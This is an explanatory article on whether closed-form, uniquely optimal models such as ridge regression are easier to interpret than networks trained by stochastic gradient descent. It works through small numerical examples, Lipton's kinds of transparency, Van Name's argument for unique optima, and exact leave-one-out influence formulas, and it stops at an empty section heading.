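# Are exactly solved models easier to interpret than models trained by stochastic gradient descent?

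## How does an exactly solved model differ from one trained step by step?

In machine learning, an exactly solved model is one whose parameters come from a formula, or from a procedure that provably reaches the single best fit to the training data. Nearly all neural networks, including those behind chatbots and image recognisers, are instead trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A program starts with random parameters and corrects them in small steps, each calculated from a few randomly chosen examples. Two runs of SGD on the same data can produce different models. Several authors argue that exactly solved models are easier to interpret, meaning that a person has a better chance of understanding how such a model gets from input to output, and why training produced this model and not another. Whether they are right depends partly on which meaning of "exactly solved" is used, as the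 phrase has more than one.

### Parameters, loss and minima

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. A regression model predicts a number instead. Both contain parameters, the numbers that training sets from the data. Wang and Ji (2025), in *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, give an example from six flats near Beihang University, to which they fit the rule

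rent = 82.6 × floor area + 228.4

in yuan a month. The parameters are 82.6 and 228.4, and 82.6 has a plain reading: each extra square metre adds about 82.6 yuan to the rent.

A still smaller model has one parameter, a weight w. It multiplies the input x by w to get a score, then answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose the training data are just two points: x = 1 with the label y = +1, and x = −2 with the label y = −1. To choose w, training needs a measure of how badly any given w fits these points. That measure is the loss. The most common choice for regression adds up the squared gaps between score and label, which here comes to

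L(w) = (w − 1)² + (1 − 2w)².

The loss L is 2 at w = 0 and 1 at w = 1. Its slope is 10w − 6, which is zero at w = 0.6, where the loss is 0.2.

A global minimum is a setting of the parameters where the loss is as low as it can be. A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves, though a distant setting may be better, so a method that moves only by small improvements can get stuck there. This cannot happen if the loss is convex, meaning that between any two settings its graph never rises above the straight line joining their two losses. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convexity*, a chapter of an online textbook, proves that every local minimum of a convex function is global. If a local minimum were not global, some other setting would have a lower loss, and a tiny step along the straight line towards it would already lower the loss. That contradicts the definition of a local minimum.

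A convex loss can still have many minima or none. The same chapter gives two convex functions as examples. The function max(|x| − 1, 0) is flat at its lowest value from −1 to 1, while eˣ keeps falling towards zero as x decreases and has no minimum. A loss is strictly convex if, between any two different settings, its graph lies strictly below the line joining them, and such a loss has at most one minimum.

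### The ridge formula

Real models have many weights. Put the training inputs into a matrix X, one row per example and one column per feature (a feature is one measured quantity, such as floor area), and put the labels into a column y. With the weights in a column w, the scores for the whole training set are Xw. Least squares, which Legendre published in 1805 for working out the orbits of comets, looks for the w that minimises ‖Xw − y‖², the sum of the squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights:

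J(w) = ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is a positive number that the user picks. At a minimum the slope of J is zero in every direction, so

2Xᵀ(Xw − y) + 2λw = 0.

Collecting the terms in w gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the matrix in brackets gives the closed-form solution:

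w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

J is convex, so any point where its slope is zero is a global minimum. There is exactly one such point if XᵀX + λI has an inverse, and the course notes *Ridge Regression* prove that it does for every positive λ. The matrix XᵀX stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, each by a factor of zero or more. Adding λI increases every factor by λ, so all of them are positive and the matrix has an inverse. When λ = 0, a factor can be zero, for instance when two features are identical or there are more features than examples, and infinitely many weight vectors then share the lowest loss.

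In the two-point example, the matrices shrink to single numbers. XᵀX is 1² + (−2)² = 5, and Xᵀy is 1·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 3, so w = 3/(5 + λ). With no penalty, this is the 0.6 found above. With λ = 1, it is 0.5. Each λ gives one exact answer, but somebody still has to choose λ. According to *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026), practitioners typically fit the model with several values and keep the one that predicts best on data held back from training.

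Ridge regression predicts numbers, so using it as a classifier only requires coding the classes as numbers. *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifier*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, describes a tool that codes one class as +1 and the other as −1, fits a ridge regression to those codes, and classifies a new input by the sign of its score. For more than two classes, the tool fits one set of scores per class and picks the class with the highest score.

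Squared loss is a slightly odd choice for classification. At w = 0.6, the point x = −2 gets a score of −1.2, which is on the correct side of zero but still adds 0.04 to the loss because it overshoots the target of −1. scikit-learn's *Linear Models* says the choice "might seem questionable" but can give similar accuracy in practice to losses designed for classification.

### Stochastic gradient descent

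Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* gives two reasons to train in steps instead of using a formula. First, with n examples and d features, computing XᵀX takes on the order of nd² operations and solving the resulting system takes about d³, which is infeasible when d runs into the millions. Second, the formula depends on squared loss and linear scores, for which setting the slope to zero gives a linear equation. With the usual classification loss, or with nonlinear layers between input and output, no closed-form solution exists.

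SGD avoids both obstacles by looking at one example, or a small batch, at a time. For a single example with features x and label y, the update for squared loss is

w ← w − η(wᵀx − y)x

where wᵀx is the score and η, the step size, is a small positive number. (Textbooks usually halve the squared error so that the 2 from differentiating it cancels.) The bracket is the signed error. If the score is too high the update shifts the weights so as to lower it, and if the score is too low it raises it. For linear models this is the least-mean-squares method that Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, and the same idea, applied to far more complicated losses, trains neural networks.

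When a model is trained step by step, the order in which it visits the points can change the result, even if the data, starting weight and step size stay the same. Suppose training on the same two points starts at w = 0 with η = 0.2. If x = 1 comes first, the score is 0 and the error is −1, so w rises to 0.2. At x = −2, the score is then −0.4 and the label is −1, so the error is 0.6 and the update adds 0.2 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.24. The pass ends at w = 0.44. In the reverse order, the point at −2 raises w from 0 to 0.4 and the point at 1 adds 0.12, so the pass ends at w = 0.52.

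More passes do not close the gap. In the first order, the weight after each pass is 0.44, 0.510, 0.522 and settles near 0.524. In the reverse order, it is 0.52, 0.603, 0.617 and settles near 0.619, so neither order settles at 0.6. The weight w has entered a loop in which the point at 1 always raises it to 0.619 and the point at −2 always lowers it to 0.524. The order of the visits decides only which value w has when the pass ends. Bertsekas (2015), in *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization*, describes this as the typical behaviour of such methods with a small constant step. The weights at each position in the cycle converge, but to different points, even for linear least squares.

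The kind of shuffling matters too. Raschka, in *Fitting a model via closed-form equations vs. Gradient Descent*, lists three common variants, and they come out differently on these two points:

- Shuffle the data once and keep that order. The weight settles at 0.524 or 0.619, as above.
- Shuffle again before every pass. The weight at the end of each pass keeps moving about between those two values for ever, with a long-run average of about 0.571.
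- Draw one point at random at every step. The weight roams over a wider range, between 0.5 and 1, but its average is exactly 0.6.

Shrinking the steps fixes this. For a small step η, the two resting values are (3 − 4η)/(5 − 4η) and (3 − 2η)/(5 − 4η). At η = 0.02 they are 0.593 and 0.602, and both approach 3/5 as η goes to zero. If the steps shrink too fast, the weight stalls before it gets there, but a schedule such as 0.2/k on the kth pass brings it to 3/5 in either order. So for this model, SGD can find the closed-form answer with enough passes and a suitable schedule.

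The models with w = 0.44, 0.52, 0.524, 0.6 and 0.619 are identical as classifiers, giving +1 to every positive input and −1 to every negative one, and differ only in their scores. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the least-squares answer is itself only an estimate from limited data, with an error of order 1/√n, so jitter smaller than that does not reduce accuracy on new examples. But someone reading the weight would still see 0.52 in one run and 0.62 in another.

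### Four properties that come apart

Ridge regression differs from a neural network trained by SGD in at least four ways, so anyone who argues that one is easier to interpret needs to identify which of those differences makes it easier.

*Closed form* means that a fixed formula gives the parameters. The term describes how the parameters are computed, and other methods can arrive at the same ones. The scikit-learn ridge classifier, for example, has a solver that applies the formula and others that improve an answer step by step. Two more, "sag" and "saga", visit the data in random order and accept a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. All of these solvers should find the same weights to within a small tolerance.

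*Global optimality* means that no other setting has a lower loss. It depends on which loss is chosen, so an exact solution can still describe the data badly. Dive into Deep Learning shows this with twenty points on the line y = 2x, one of whose labels has been changed to 10,000 by a typing error. The least-squares slope jumps from 2.00 to 22.88, while the slope that minimises the absolute error stays at 2.00. Both fits are optimal for their own loss, but the slope of 22.88 is badly misleading about the other nineteen points.

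*Uniqueness* means that only one setting of the weights reaches the lowest loss. Copying the single feature of the two-point example into a second column gives the model two weights and a score of (w₁ + w₂)x. Every pair of weights that adds up to 0.6 is then a global minimum, including (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (100.6, −100). These pairs all make the same predictions, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from them about which feature matters. The starting point determines which pair SGD finds, because each update adds the same amount to both weights, which preserves their difference. A run that starts at (1, 0) moves toward (0.8, −0.2).

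Ridge regression gives both weights the value 3/(10 + λ), which approaches 0.3 as λ shrinks to zero. That limit is the shortest of all the minimising weight vectors, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that there is always exactly one shortest. A formula can therefore give a single answer to a problem with infinitely many solutions by including a rule for choosing among them.

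Convexity alone does not guarantee a unique solution. The lasso, a relative of ridge regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, is also convex, but *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) points out that it is not strictly convex and need not have a unique solution. With the copied feature, any split of the total weight into two non-negative parts gives the same value of the lasso objective.

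A training procedure is *deterministic* if running it on the same data always gives the same model. The model may still be poor, and other models may fit the data equally well.

The table sets these four against six ways of training, including logistic regression and recursive least squares. Logistic regression keeps the linear score but uses a loss built for classification, log(1 + e^(−y·score)) for each point. On the two-point data, that loss keeps falling as w grows, so, like eˣ, it has no minimum. Adding the penalty w² creates exactly one minimum, near w = 0.472, but no formula gives that value, so a computer has to search for it. Recursive least squares is an online learner, meaning it updates after each example arrives. Unlike SGD, it keeps enough running totals to give the exact answer for all the data so far.

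| Training method | Closed form? | Global minimum? | Only one minimum? | Same result every run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with duplicated features | Yes, with a rule for choosing among the minima | Yes | No, infinitely many | Yes, under that rule |
| Ridge regression, λ fixed and positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regularised logistic regression | No | Yes, as closely as the user likes | Yes | Up to a small tolerance |
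| Recursive least squares with a ridge penalty | Yes, one example at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes, in any data order, apart from rounding |
| Closed-form classifier on random features | For the output weights only | For the output weights only | For the output weights only | No, unless the seed is fixed |
| Neural network with a fixed seed | No | No guarantee | Generally not | Yes, if hardware and software repeat the same arithmetic |

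The last two rows don't fit a simple division into exact and inexact models. A classifier on random features passes the input through a fixed layer of randomly drawn calculations, then solves for the final weights with the ridge or least-squares formula. A tiny version with one such calculation has the score v·max(0, ux), where u is drawn at random from 1 and −1. If u = 1, the random layer turns the inputs 1 and −2 into 1 and 0, and least squares gives v = 1. If u = −1, it turns them into 0 and 2, and least squares gives v = −0.5. Each v is the unique global minimum for its draw, but the first model gives every negative input a score of zero, while the second does that to every positive input. An exact method can therefore vary from run to run, and here it varies more than SGD did in the one-weight model.

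If training adjusts u as well as v, the model becomes a neural network with one hidden unit. Both solutions are still global minima, each with a loss of 1, and they still behave differently. SGD would reach the same solution on every run with a fixed seed, but a different seed could lead to the other. If the training data include a second copy of the point at −2, the solution with positive u has a loss of 2, while the other has a loss of 1. The solution with positive u is then only a local minimum, and an SGD run that settles there will do so again whenever it is repeated with the same seed.

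## Why would a unique, reproducible solution be easier to interpret?

Fixing the seed makes an SGD run repeatable, but the seed still partly explains why the run ended at these weights and not others. Ridge regression has a shorter explanation, because no other weights minimise the objective. Several authors count this in favour of exactly solved models, though they disagree about how much it helps someone understand the result.

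### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as the 82.6 yuan per square metre did in the rent example.
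- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure itself, for instance because they can prove where it ends.

Lipton considers linear models algorithmically transparent because the shape of their loss is known and training provably converges to a unique solution, even on new datasets. This guarantee is useful when a model is retrained automatically on new data. Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote, and Lipton adds that humans lack all three kinds of transparency, including this one.

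The proof that a linear model has a unique solution needs a condition that Lipton leaves out. Least squares with a duplicated feature has infinitely many minima, and logistic regression without a penalty can have none. Adding a ridge penalty gives each a unique minimum, so the guarantee covers linear models with that penalty but not every linear model.

Lipton also does not claim that linear models are interpretable in general. Nobody can simulate a linear model with very many features, and a weight on a heavily engineered feature has no plain meaning. Linear models often need such features to match a deep network that works on nearly raw data, so a user who gains algorithmic transparency may lose decomposability. A compact neural network could be more transparent than a large linear model. An earlier version of the argument, KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), says that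 algorithmic transparency would let someone say conclusively whether a model is the best in its class, but that people outside machine learning who ask for interpretability usually want to know what the model is doing.

*Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online book, also distinguishes knowing how an algorithm learns from knowing what it learned. It rates the least squares algorithm as highly transparent and deep learning as less so. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, notes that a training algorithm can be fully transparent even when its user understands neither the finished model nor any single prediction.

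In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) write that a linear model is transparent because the user can understand its error surface, the graph of the loss over all parameter settings. The user can therefore understand how the model will act in every situation. A deep network's error surface may be opaque because nobody can observe all of it and training has to approximate a solution with heuristics such as SGD.

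The contrast between the two surfaces is fair, but it doesn't follow that the exactly solved model is easier to interpret. An error surface shows how the error varies with the parameters, not how the model's output varies with its input. In the two-point example, the surface is the parabola (w − 1)² + (1 − 2w)², which shows that training will end at w = 0.6. To find out what the model does with an input of 7, the reader needs the formula for the score, wx, which would be just as simple if the error surface were complicated.

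Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also treat the three levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The network with one hidden unit, v·max(0, ux), is a counterexample. It is simulatable, because a person can work out its score by hand with two multiplications and a comparison, but it is not algorithmically transparent, because its training can end in either of two quite different solutions.

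In *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, Draganov and Dohn (2023) make a similar complaint about tSNE and UMAP, two gradient-based methods that reduce data with many features to a simple map. Researchers use these maps to explain what AI models have learned, but the methods are not themselves explainable, because it is unclear what anyone can conclude from a UMAP map about the data behind it. Draganov and Dohn try to address this by relating UMAP to classical techniques. The boldest argument for unique solutions starts from the same concern.

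### Van Name's argument

Joseph Van Name came to machine learning through cryptography, while studying cryptographic functions for a cryptocurrency he had launched. He argues that a model which globally optimises its objective should count as inherently interpretable. His name for the kind of training he wants is pseudodeterministic: the objective has exactly one local optimum, so gradient training ends in the same model wherever it starts. (He maximises a "fitness" instead of minimising a loss, which is the same task with the sign reversed.)

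He gives three main reasons:

1. The trained model contains no random information left over from its starting point, so nobody interpreting it has to make sense of noise.
2. The model inherits the symmetries of its training data.
3. A problem with exactly one solution is well posed, in the mathematicians' phrase, and it is easier to prove theorems about well-posed problems than about ill-posed ones.

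He also takes it as a good sign when different algorithms reach the same answer. One of his inventions, the LSRDR, replaces a collection of large matrices with small ones that resemble them as closely as possible. He can compute it by gradient ascent or by an iteration that uses no gradients, and he regards this as evidence that the problem "behaves mathematically".

The first reason is close to true by definition, because if there is one optimum and training finds it, the result depends only on the data and the objective. The second is a theorem. But it takes a further argument to show that these properties help a person understand the solution.

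### Why a unique solution keeps the data's symmetry

Van Name proved the symmetry result for his own models, but the proof works for any objective. Let J(w) be the objective, and let g be a reversible change of the parameters such that J(g(w)) = J(w) for every w. Suppose w* is a global minimum. Then J(g(w*)) = J(w*), so g(w*) is also a global minimum. If there is only one global minimum, then g(w*) = w*.

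Symmetry in the data can make the objective symmetric too. Suppose the objective J(w; D), with parameters w and dataset D, stays the same when we transform the data by T and the parameters by g, so that J(g(w); T(D)) = J(w; D). If T only rearranges the examples in D, then T(D) = D, so J(g(w); D) = J(w; D) and the proof applies.

For example, a linear model with an intercept, wx + b, can be fitted by least squares to four training points: (1, +1), (−1, −1), (2, +1) and (−2, −1). Reversing the sign of every input and label leaves this set of points unchanged, and it has the same effect on the squared loss as replacing b with −b. So if (w, b) minimizes the loss, (w, −b) does too. The least-squares solution is unique here, so b must be zero. A reader therefore knows, without fitting the model, that it gives opposite scores to opposite inputs.

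Van Name's data are pairs of vectors. If every pair (x, y) occurs as often as its reverse (y, x), then the operator that training finds is its own adjoint, provided that the optimum is unique and the measure of the operator's size treats an operator and its adjoint alike. For a matrix of real numbers, this means that the entries above the diagonal mirror those below. A 100 × 100 matrix of this kind has at most 5,050 different entries instead of 10,000, which modestly reduces how much a reader has to interpret.

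When the optimum is not unique, g still maps optima to optima, but a single optimum may not be symmetric. Suppose the training data are (1, +1) and (−1, +1), which a reflection leaves unchanged, and the model is again v·max(0, ux). In one set of solutions, u is positive, and the network fits the first point exactly but outputs zero at the second. In the other, u is negative and the reverse happens. Both have a loss of 1, and the starting weights determine which one training finds. A person who studied only one of these networks might conclude that positive and negative inputs mean different things, even though both points have the same label.

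In this example, the only networks of this form that treat both sides alike output zero everywhere, and their loss is 2. The best models are all asymmetric, so no training method could produce a symmetric one without a worse fit.

The proof also has a consequence for neural networks in general. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A strictly unique optimum would therefore have to stay the same under every such swap, so all the units in a layer would have identical weights and could do no more together than a single unit. This means an ordinary network that makes use of its width cannot have a strictly unique optimum. At most, its optimum can be unique up to symmetry, a qualification Van Name often adds. He also describes a weaker goal, that all local optima should have the same fitness, in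 which case symmetries will typically relate them.

### What is left over from the starting point

The two-point model with its feature copied into a second column shows what "leftover random information" means. Gradient steps bring the sum of the two weights to 0.6 but never change their difference, so a run that starts at (a, b) ends at

w₁ = 0.3 + (a − b)/2 and w₂ = 0.3 − (a − b)/2.

If a and b came from a random number generator, so did half of what a reader sees in the final weights, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

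A ridge penalty adds 2λw₁ to the slope of the loss in the first weight and 2λw₂ to the slope in the second. The penalty shrinks the larger weight faster, so each step of size η multiplies the difference between the weights by 1 − 2ηλ. Symmetry gives the end point without calculating the steps. Swapping the two weights leaves the objective unchanged and the optimum is unique, so the weights must be equal at the optimum, as the ridge formula showed.

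With λ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and a start at (1, 0), full gradient descent goes as follows:

| Steps taken | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.787 | −0.193 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 0.749 | −0.155 | 0.594 |
| 100 | 0.480 | 0.114 | 0.594 |
| 500 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.594 |

The sum is correct after two steps, but the difference takes about 69 steps to halve. If training stopped as soon as the predictions stopped changing, the model would predict like the exact solution, but its weights would still depend on their starting values. So an objective with a unique optimum removes this dependence only if training runs long enough to reach the optimum.

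This example is a simple case of a general rule. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that when a network has more parameters than numbers to fit, and can fit them all, many parameter settings reach the global minimum, and the question becomes which of them training will find. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) proves that, given a technical condition, each continuous symmetry of the loss has a corresponding quantity that stays constant during training. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The result resembles Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities in physics.

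In the duplicated-feature model, the symmetry is that adding any amount to one weight and subtracting it from the other leaves the output unchanged, and the conserved quantity is w₁ − w₂. In the network v·max(0, ux), doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged, and the conserved quantity is u² − v². On the original two points, 1 and −2, training from u = 1, v = 0 leads to u = 1.272, v = 0.786, while training from u = 2, v = 0 leads to u = 2.058, v = 0.486. The product uv is 1 in both cases, so the two networks give the same score to every input.

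In larger models, the starting point can affect quantities that researchers like to inspect. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) analyses a two-layer linear network that learns to scale its input. The conserved quantities at the start of training determine the singular values of the learned weight matrices, which are the factors by which each matrix stretches space in its main directions. These factors therefore partly reflect the initialisation, not just the data.

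Fixing these problems does not require a closed-form solution. Weight decay is the common practice of shrinking all weights a little at every step, which in plain gradient descent amounts to a ridge penalty. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), a study of conservation laws for ResNets and transformers, proves that any quantity conserved under weight decay is a quantity conserved without it, applied to weights scaled up to undo the shrinkage. It follows that w₁ − w₂ and u² − v² both shrink exponentially toward zero, as in the table.

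The random sampling in SGD may also push some models towards more orderly solutions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes a result that symmetries in the loss favour certain constraints on the weights, and that training satisfies these constraints more readily when weight decay or gradient noise is large. For linear models, the random start can be avoided by setting the initial weights to zero. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that both gradient descent and SGD then converge to the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, if one exists, and this vector has a closed-form expression.

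Weight decay cannot remove all dependence on the starting weights, however. In the reflected example, with training points at 1 and −1, a moderate penalty on u² + v² forces u and v to the same size, but the solutions with positive and negative u both remain. They are separate minima with different predictions, and the starting weights still determine which one training reaches. This kind of dependence should worry someone interpreting a neural network, and only a change to the objective or the model can remove it.

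### Van Name's experiments

Van Name's evidence that some richer models avoid the problem is mostly experimental. In one set of experiments, he trained the operators described above on randomly generated pairs of vectors, starting gradient ascent from different points. When he always reached the same optimum, he presumed it was the only one, though he says he has no proof.

How much this shows depends on the number of runs. If a second optimum attracts a tenth of all starting points, 20 runs would miss it about 12% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring that below 5%. Either number of runs would probably miss an optimum that attracts one start in a thousand. Van Name thinks optima that hard to find don't matter in practice. That is reasonable for predicting what training will do, but it is weaker than ridge regression's guarantee of a single optimum.

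He has a partial mathematical reason to expect one optimum. His objective is concave over any convex set of operators, which rules out local optima with different values. But his models use only operators built from at most n matrices, with their overall size fixed at 1, and these operators do not form a convex set. He suggests that if several optima appear, raising n should make them merge.

The known failure of reproducibility occurs with real numbers and n = 1, when a single matrix A defines the operator. The fitness then contains the logarithm of (y·Ax)² for each training pair, and it falls to minus infinity when y·Ax is zero. Gradient ascent cannot cross that point to change the sign of y·Ax, so each run keeps the signs it started with. With complex numbers, y·Ax can move around zero, so the barrier disappears. Van Name reports that even in the failing case, two runs have a high chance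 of reaching the same model.

A reader asked whether the researcher had tried to construct training data that would produce several optima, since random data might miss an important exception. He had not, and said he had other priorities. He pointed instead to a stronger result: when he trained two models from different starting points on the same sequence of examples, they moved closer together even if neither settled on a solution. The one-weight model from the two-point example does the same. With SGD on half the squared error and a step size of 0.2, the gap between two runs is multiplied by 0.8 at x = 1 and by 0.2 at x = −2, so each pass leaves 16% of it. This shows only that the effect of the starting point fades. The order of the data can still matter, as the resting values of 0.524 and 0.619 showed.

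In one classifier, the part of the fitness that measures success at the task typically has several optima, and the designer had to add a regularisation term to get a single one. Ridge regression's penalty similarly selects one solution when features are duplicated. In both cases, the solution is unique partly because the designer added a preference, and different preferences would give different unique models.

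Van Name reports success in extending the approach to some multi-layered models for classification, word embeddings and the evaluation of ciphers, but not to convolutional networks, which process images, or to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. He finds that reproducibility becomes fragile as objectives grow more sophisticated. It is also harder to maintain when each step uses only a small batch of data, so training may have to use the whole dataset for every update. Another reader asked him to compare the performance and interpretability of an LSRDR with those of a transformer, even on a simple dataset of handwritten digits. He repeated his reasons and proposed different tasks, such as judging the security of ciphers. He has measured whether runs agree and has interpreted some of the resulting models himself, but he has not tested whether other people understand them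 better.

### Does removing the randomness help a reader?

Whether uniqueness helps depends partly on what the reader studies. Two copies of the network v·max(0, ux) with different u and v but the same product make identical predictions, so the difference doesn't matter to someone who studies only the predictions. It is also easy to remove after training by reporting the product instead of the two weights. In the duplicated-feature model, a reader could likewise report the sum of the weights.

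The sum of the weights is enough only while the two columns agree. Suppose the columns are readings from two sensors that matched throughout training, and one sensor later fails and reads zero. For a true reading of 1, the exact ridge solution with a tiny penalty gives a score of about 0.3 whichever sensor fails. The model with weights (0.8, −0.2) gives 0.8 if the second sensor fails but −0.2 if the first one does, which changes the predicted class. The random start now affects the model's predictions, and Van Name is right that a person examining the model would be looking for a reason that does not exist. Finding out how often this happens in real networks would require comparing models trained from different seeds.

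Repeatability alone does not prevent misinterpretation. With a fixed seed, every run might end at (0.8, −0.2), and an analyst who saw the same negative weight each time could easily mistake it for a fact about the second sensor.

An exact solution can contain arbitrary choices too. Suppose the first column gives a length in metres and the second gives the same length in decimetres, so its numbers are ten times as large. Ridge regression with a tiny penalty then gives weights of about 0.006 and 0.059. After multiplication by the inputs, the decimetre column contributes a hundred times as much to the score as the metre column, although the two carry the same information. This solution is unique and the same on every computer, but its weights don't show which measurement matters. Exactness does make it clearer where to look for the cause. The penalty and the units are part of the problem's definition,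 where somebody can question them, while the effect of a random start is spread across the weights.

Readers sometimes want a model that isn't symmetric. If a hundred columns contain the same measurement, ridge regression gives each of them about 0.006. A sparse model that gives 0.6 to one column and zero to the other 99 is much easier to write down and use. Lipton connects simulatability with the common view that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones. The symmetry proof shows that this kind of sparsity conflicts with uniqueness. If the objective treats the columns alike, a unique optimum must too, so a model that relies on just one column can be optimal only if there are other optima that rely on the rest. Someone who wants to know what the data support might still choose the ridge solution, because the data give no reason to prefer any one column, but someone who has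 to check predictions by hand would choose the sparse one.

A theorem Van Name proved about a word embedding, a table that represents each word by numbers, best illustrates his hopes for well-posed problems. His table gives each word a d × d matrix. Training makes the product of the matrices, multiplied in the order of the text, as large as possible, while a constraint stops the matrices from simply growing. He worked out exactly what the best tables look like for a text of n different words, each used once, where n is at least d. Each word has a vector of length 1, and these vectors are spread evenly over the d dimensions. Each word's matrix combines its own vector with the next word's, so anyone who knows the theorem knows what every matrix in the table is for.

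Yet the solution is not unique. With four words and two dimensions, the vectors can form two perpendicular pairs at any angle to each other, and every angle gives an equally good table. The theorem is useful because it describes all the optima, and it would be just as useful if training had reached one of them at random. Van Name does not expect a proof like this to be feasible for the texts people use in practice.

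### Optimal, or merely easy?

Uniqueness and global optimality are not enough to make a model easier to interpret. For any neural network with trained weights θ₀, we can define a new objective J(θ) = ‖θ − θ₀‖². This objective is strictly convex, has a closed-form solution, and leads every training run to θ₀. The network is now the unique global optimum of an easy problem, but it is just as hard to interpret as before. Van Name claims only that the model contains no randomness beyond what is in the objective, and here the objective contains all of the model's randomness because it is defined using θ₀.

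He could object that this is a trick, and that the objective should be a short formula applied to the data. That excludes θ₀, but a short formula can still produce an unreadable result. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns a file into a string of digits. The same file always gives the same string, and no random information is added, but the function is designed so that nobody can work back from the string to the file.

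Van Name says that people can find global optima only for sufficiently easy objectives, and he treats this as another reason to expect a globally optimised model to be interpretable. But easy objectives tend to belong to simple models, such as linear ones, so his models may be interpretable because they are simple, whether or not training reaches the exact optimum. In the one-weight example, SGD stopped at 0.524 or 0.619 instead of 0.6, and the model was no harder to understand.

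Ease of optimisation doesn't reliably predict readability either. Ridge regression has a unique solution whether it uses two features or a million, but a million coefficients are much harder to read than two. A support vector machine can reach a global optimum and still produce a boundary that nobody can describe in words. The network with one hidden unit, on the other hand, has an objective with separate minima, yet a schoolchild could calculate its output. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the form of the model fixed, vary only whether training reaches a unique optimum, and then ask people to predict or explain what the models do. Van Name's experiments change the model and the objective together, so they cannot show which of the two makes his models easier to interpret.

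## Can a model's behaviour be traced to its training data?

A ridge regression with a million coefficients is hard to interpret, but we can still calculate exactly how each training example affected any prediction. This is probably the strongest practical argument for closed-form solutions. Tracing a prediction to the training data doesn't require understanding how the model computes it, so the argument holds even when nobody can make sense of the weights.

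### A prediction as a sum of labels

Substituting the ridge formula for w into the score xᵀw of a new input x gives a weighted sum of the n training labels:

score(x) = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ, where aᵢ = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

Here xᵢ holds the features of the ith training example. The coefficient aᵢ depends on the inputs and on λ but not on the labels, so raising the ith label by 1 changes the score by exactly aᵢ.

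In the two-point example with no penalty, an input of 7 gets a score of 4.2. The point (1, +1) has the coefficient 7 × 1/5 = 1.4 and contributes 1.4. The point (−2, −1) has the coefficient 7 × (−2)/5 = −2.8, which is multiplied by its label of −1 to contribute 2.8.

An example's coefficient in the prediction for its own input is its leverage:

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

An example's leverage measures how strongly it pulls the fit towards its own label, on a scale from 0 to 1. The point at 1 has a leverage of 0.2 and the point at −2 has a leverage of 0.8. The leverages add up to at most the number of features, so with 10 features and 10,000 examples the average is at most 0.001.

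### Removing one example

Leverage also gives the exact effect of deleting an example. Write A for XᵀX + λI, so that Aw = Xᵀy. Deleting example i takes xᵢxᵢᵀ away from A and xᵢyᵢ away from Xᵀy. The new weights v therefore satisfy

(A − xᵢxᵢᵀ)v = Aw − xᵢyᵢ

which rearranges to v = w − A⁻¹xᵢr, where r = yᵢ − xᵢᵀv is the new model's error on the example it never saw. This still has v on both sides. Multiplying by xᵢᵀ gives xᵢᵀv = xᵢᵀw − hᵢr, and subtracting both sides from yᵢ gives r = eᵢ + hᵢr, where eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀw is the original model's error on the same example. So r = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), and

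v = w − A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the original fit, so finding the effect of each of n examples doesn't require retraining the model n times.

For the two points, A is 5 and w is 0.6. The point at 1 has an error of 0.4, so removing it gives 0.6 − (1/5)(0.4/0.8) = 0.5. The point at −2 has an error of 0.2, so removing it gives 0.6 + (2/5)(0.2/0.2) = 1.0. Both results match the slope of the line through zero and the remaining point, which is 0.5 for (−2, −1) and 1 for (1, +1). The point at −2 has four times the effect of the other point, despite its smaller error. Its error is small because the fitted line depends heavily on it, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ corrects for that.

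An example's contribution to the sum and the effect of removing it can have opposite signs. The point at −2 contributes +2.8 to the score of 4.2, yet removing it raises the score to 7, because the other point's coefficient then grows from 1.4 to 7. Both numbers are exact, but the contribution shows the effect of changing the label, while the removal formula shows the effect of leaving out the whole example. A question about an example's "effect" therefore needs to specify which is meant.

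The formula also holds λ fixed. If the user chose λ by testing several values, training without the example might have led to a different choice.

### Adding and deleting examples in any order

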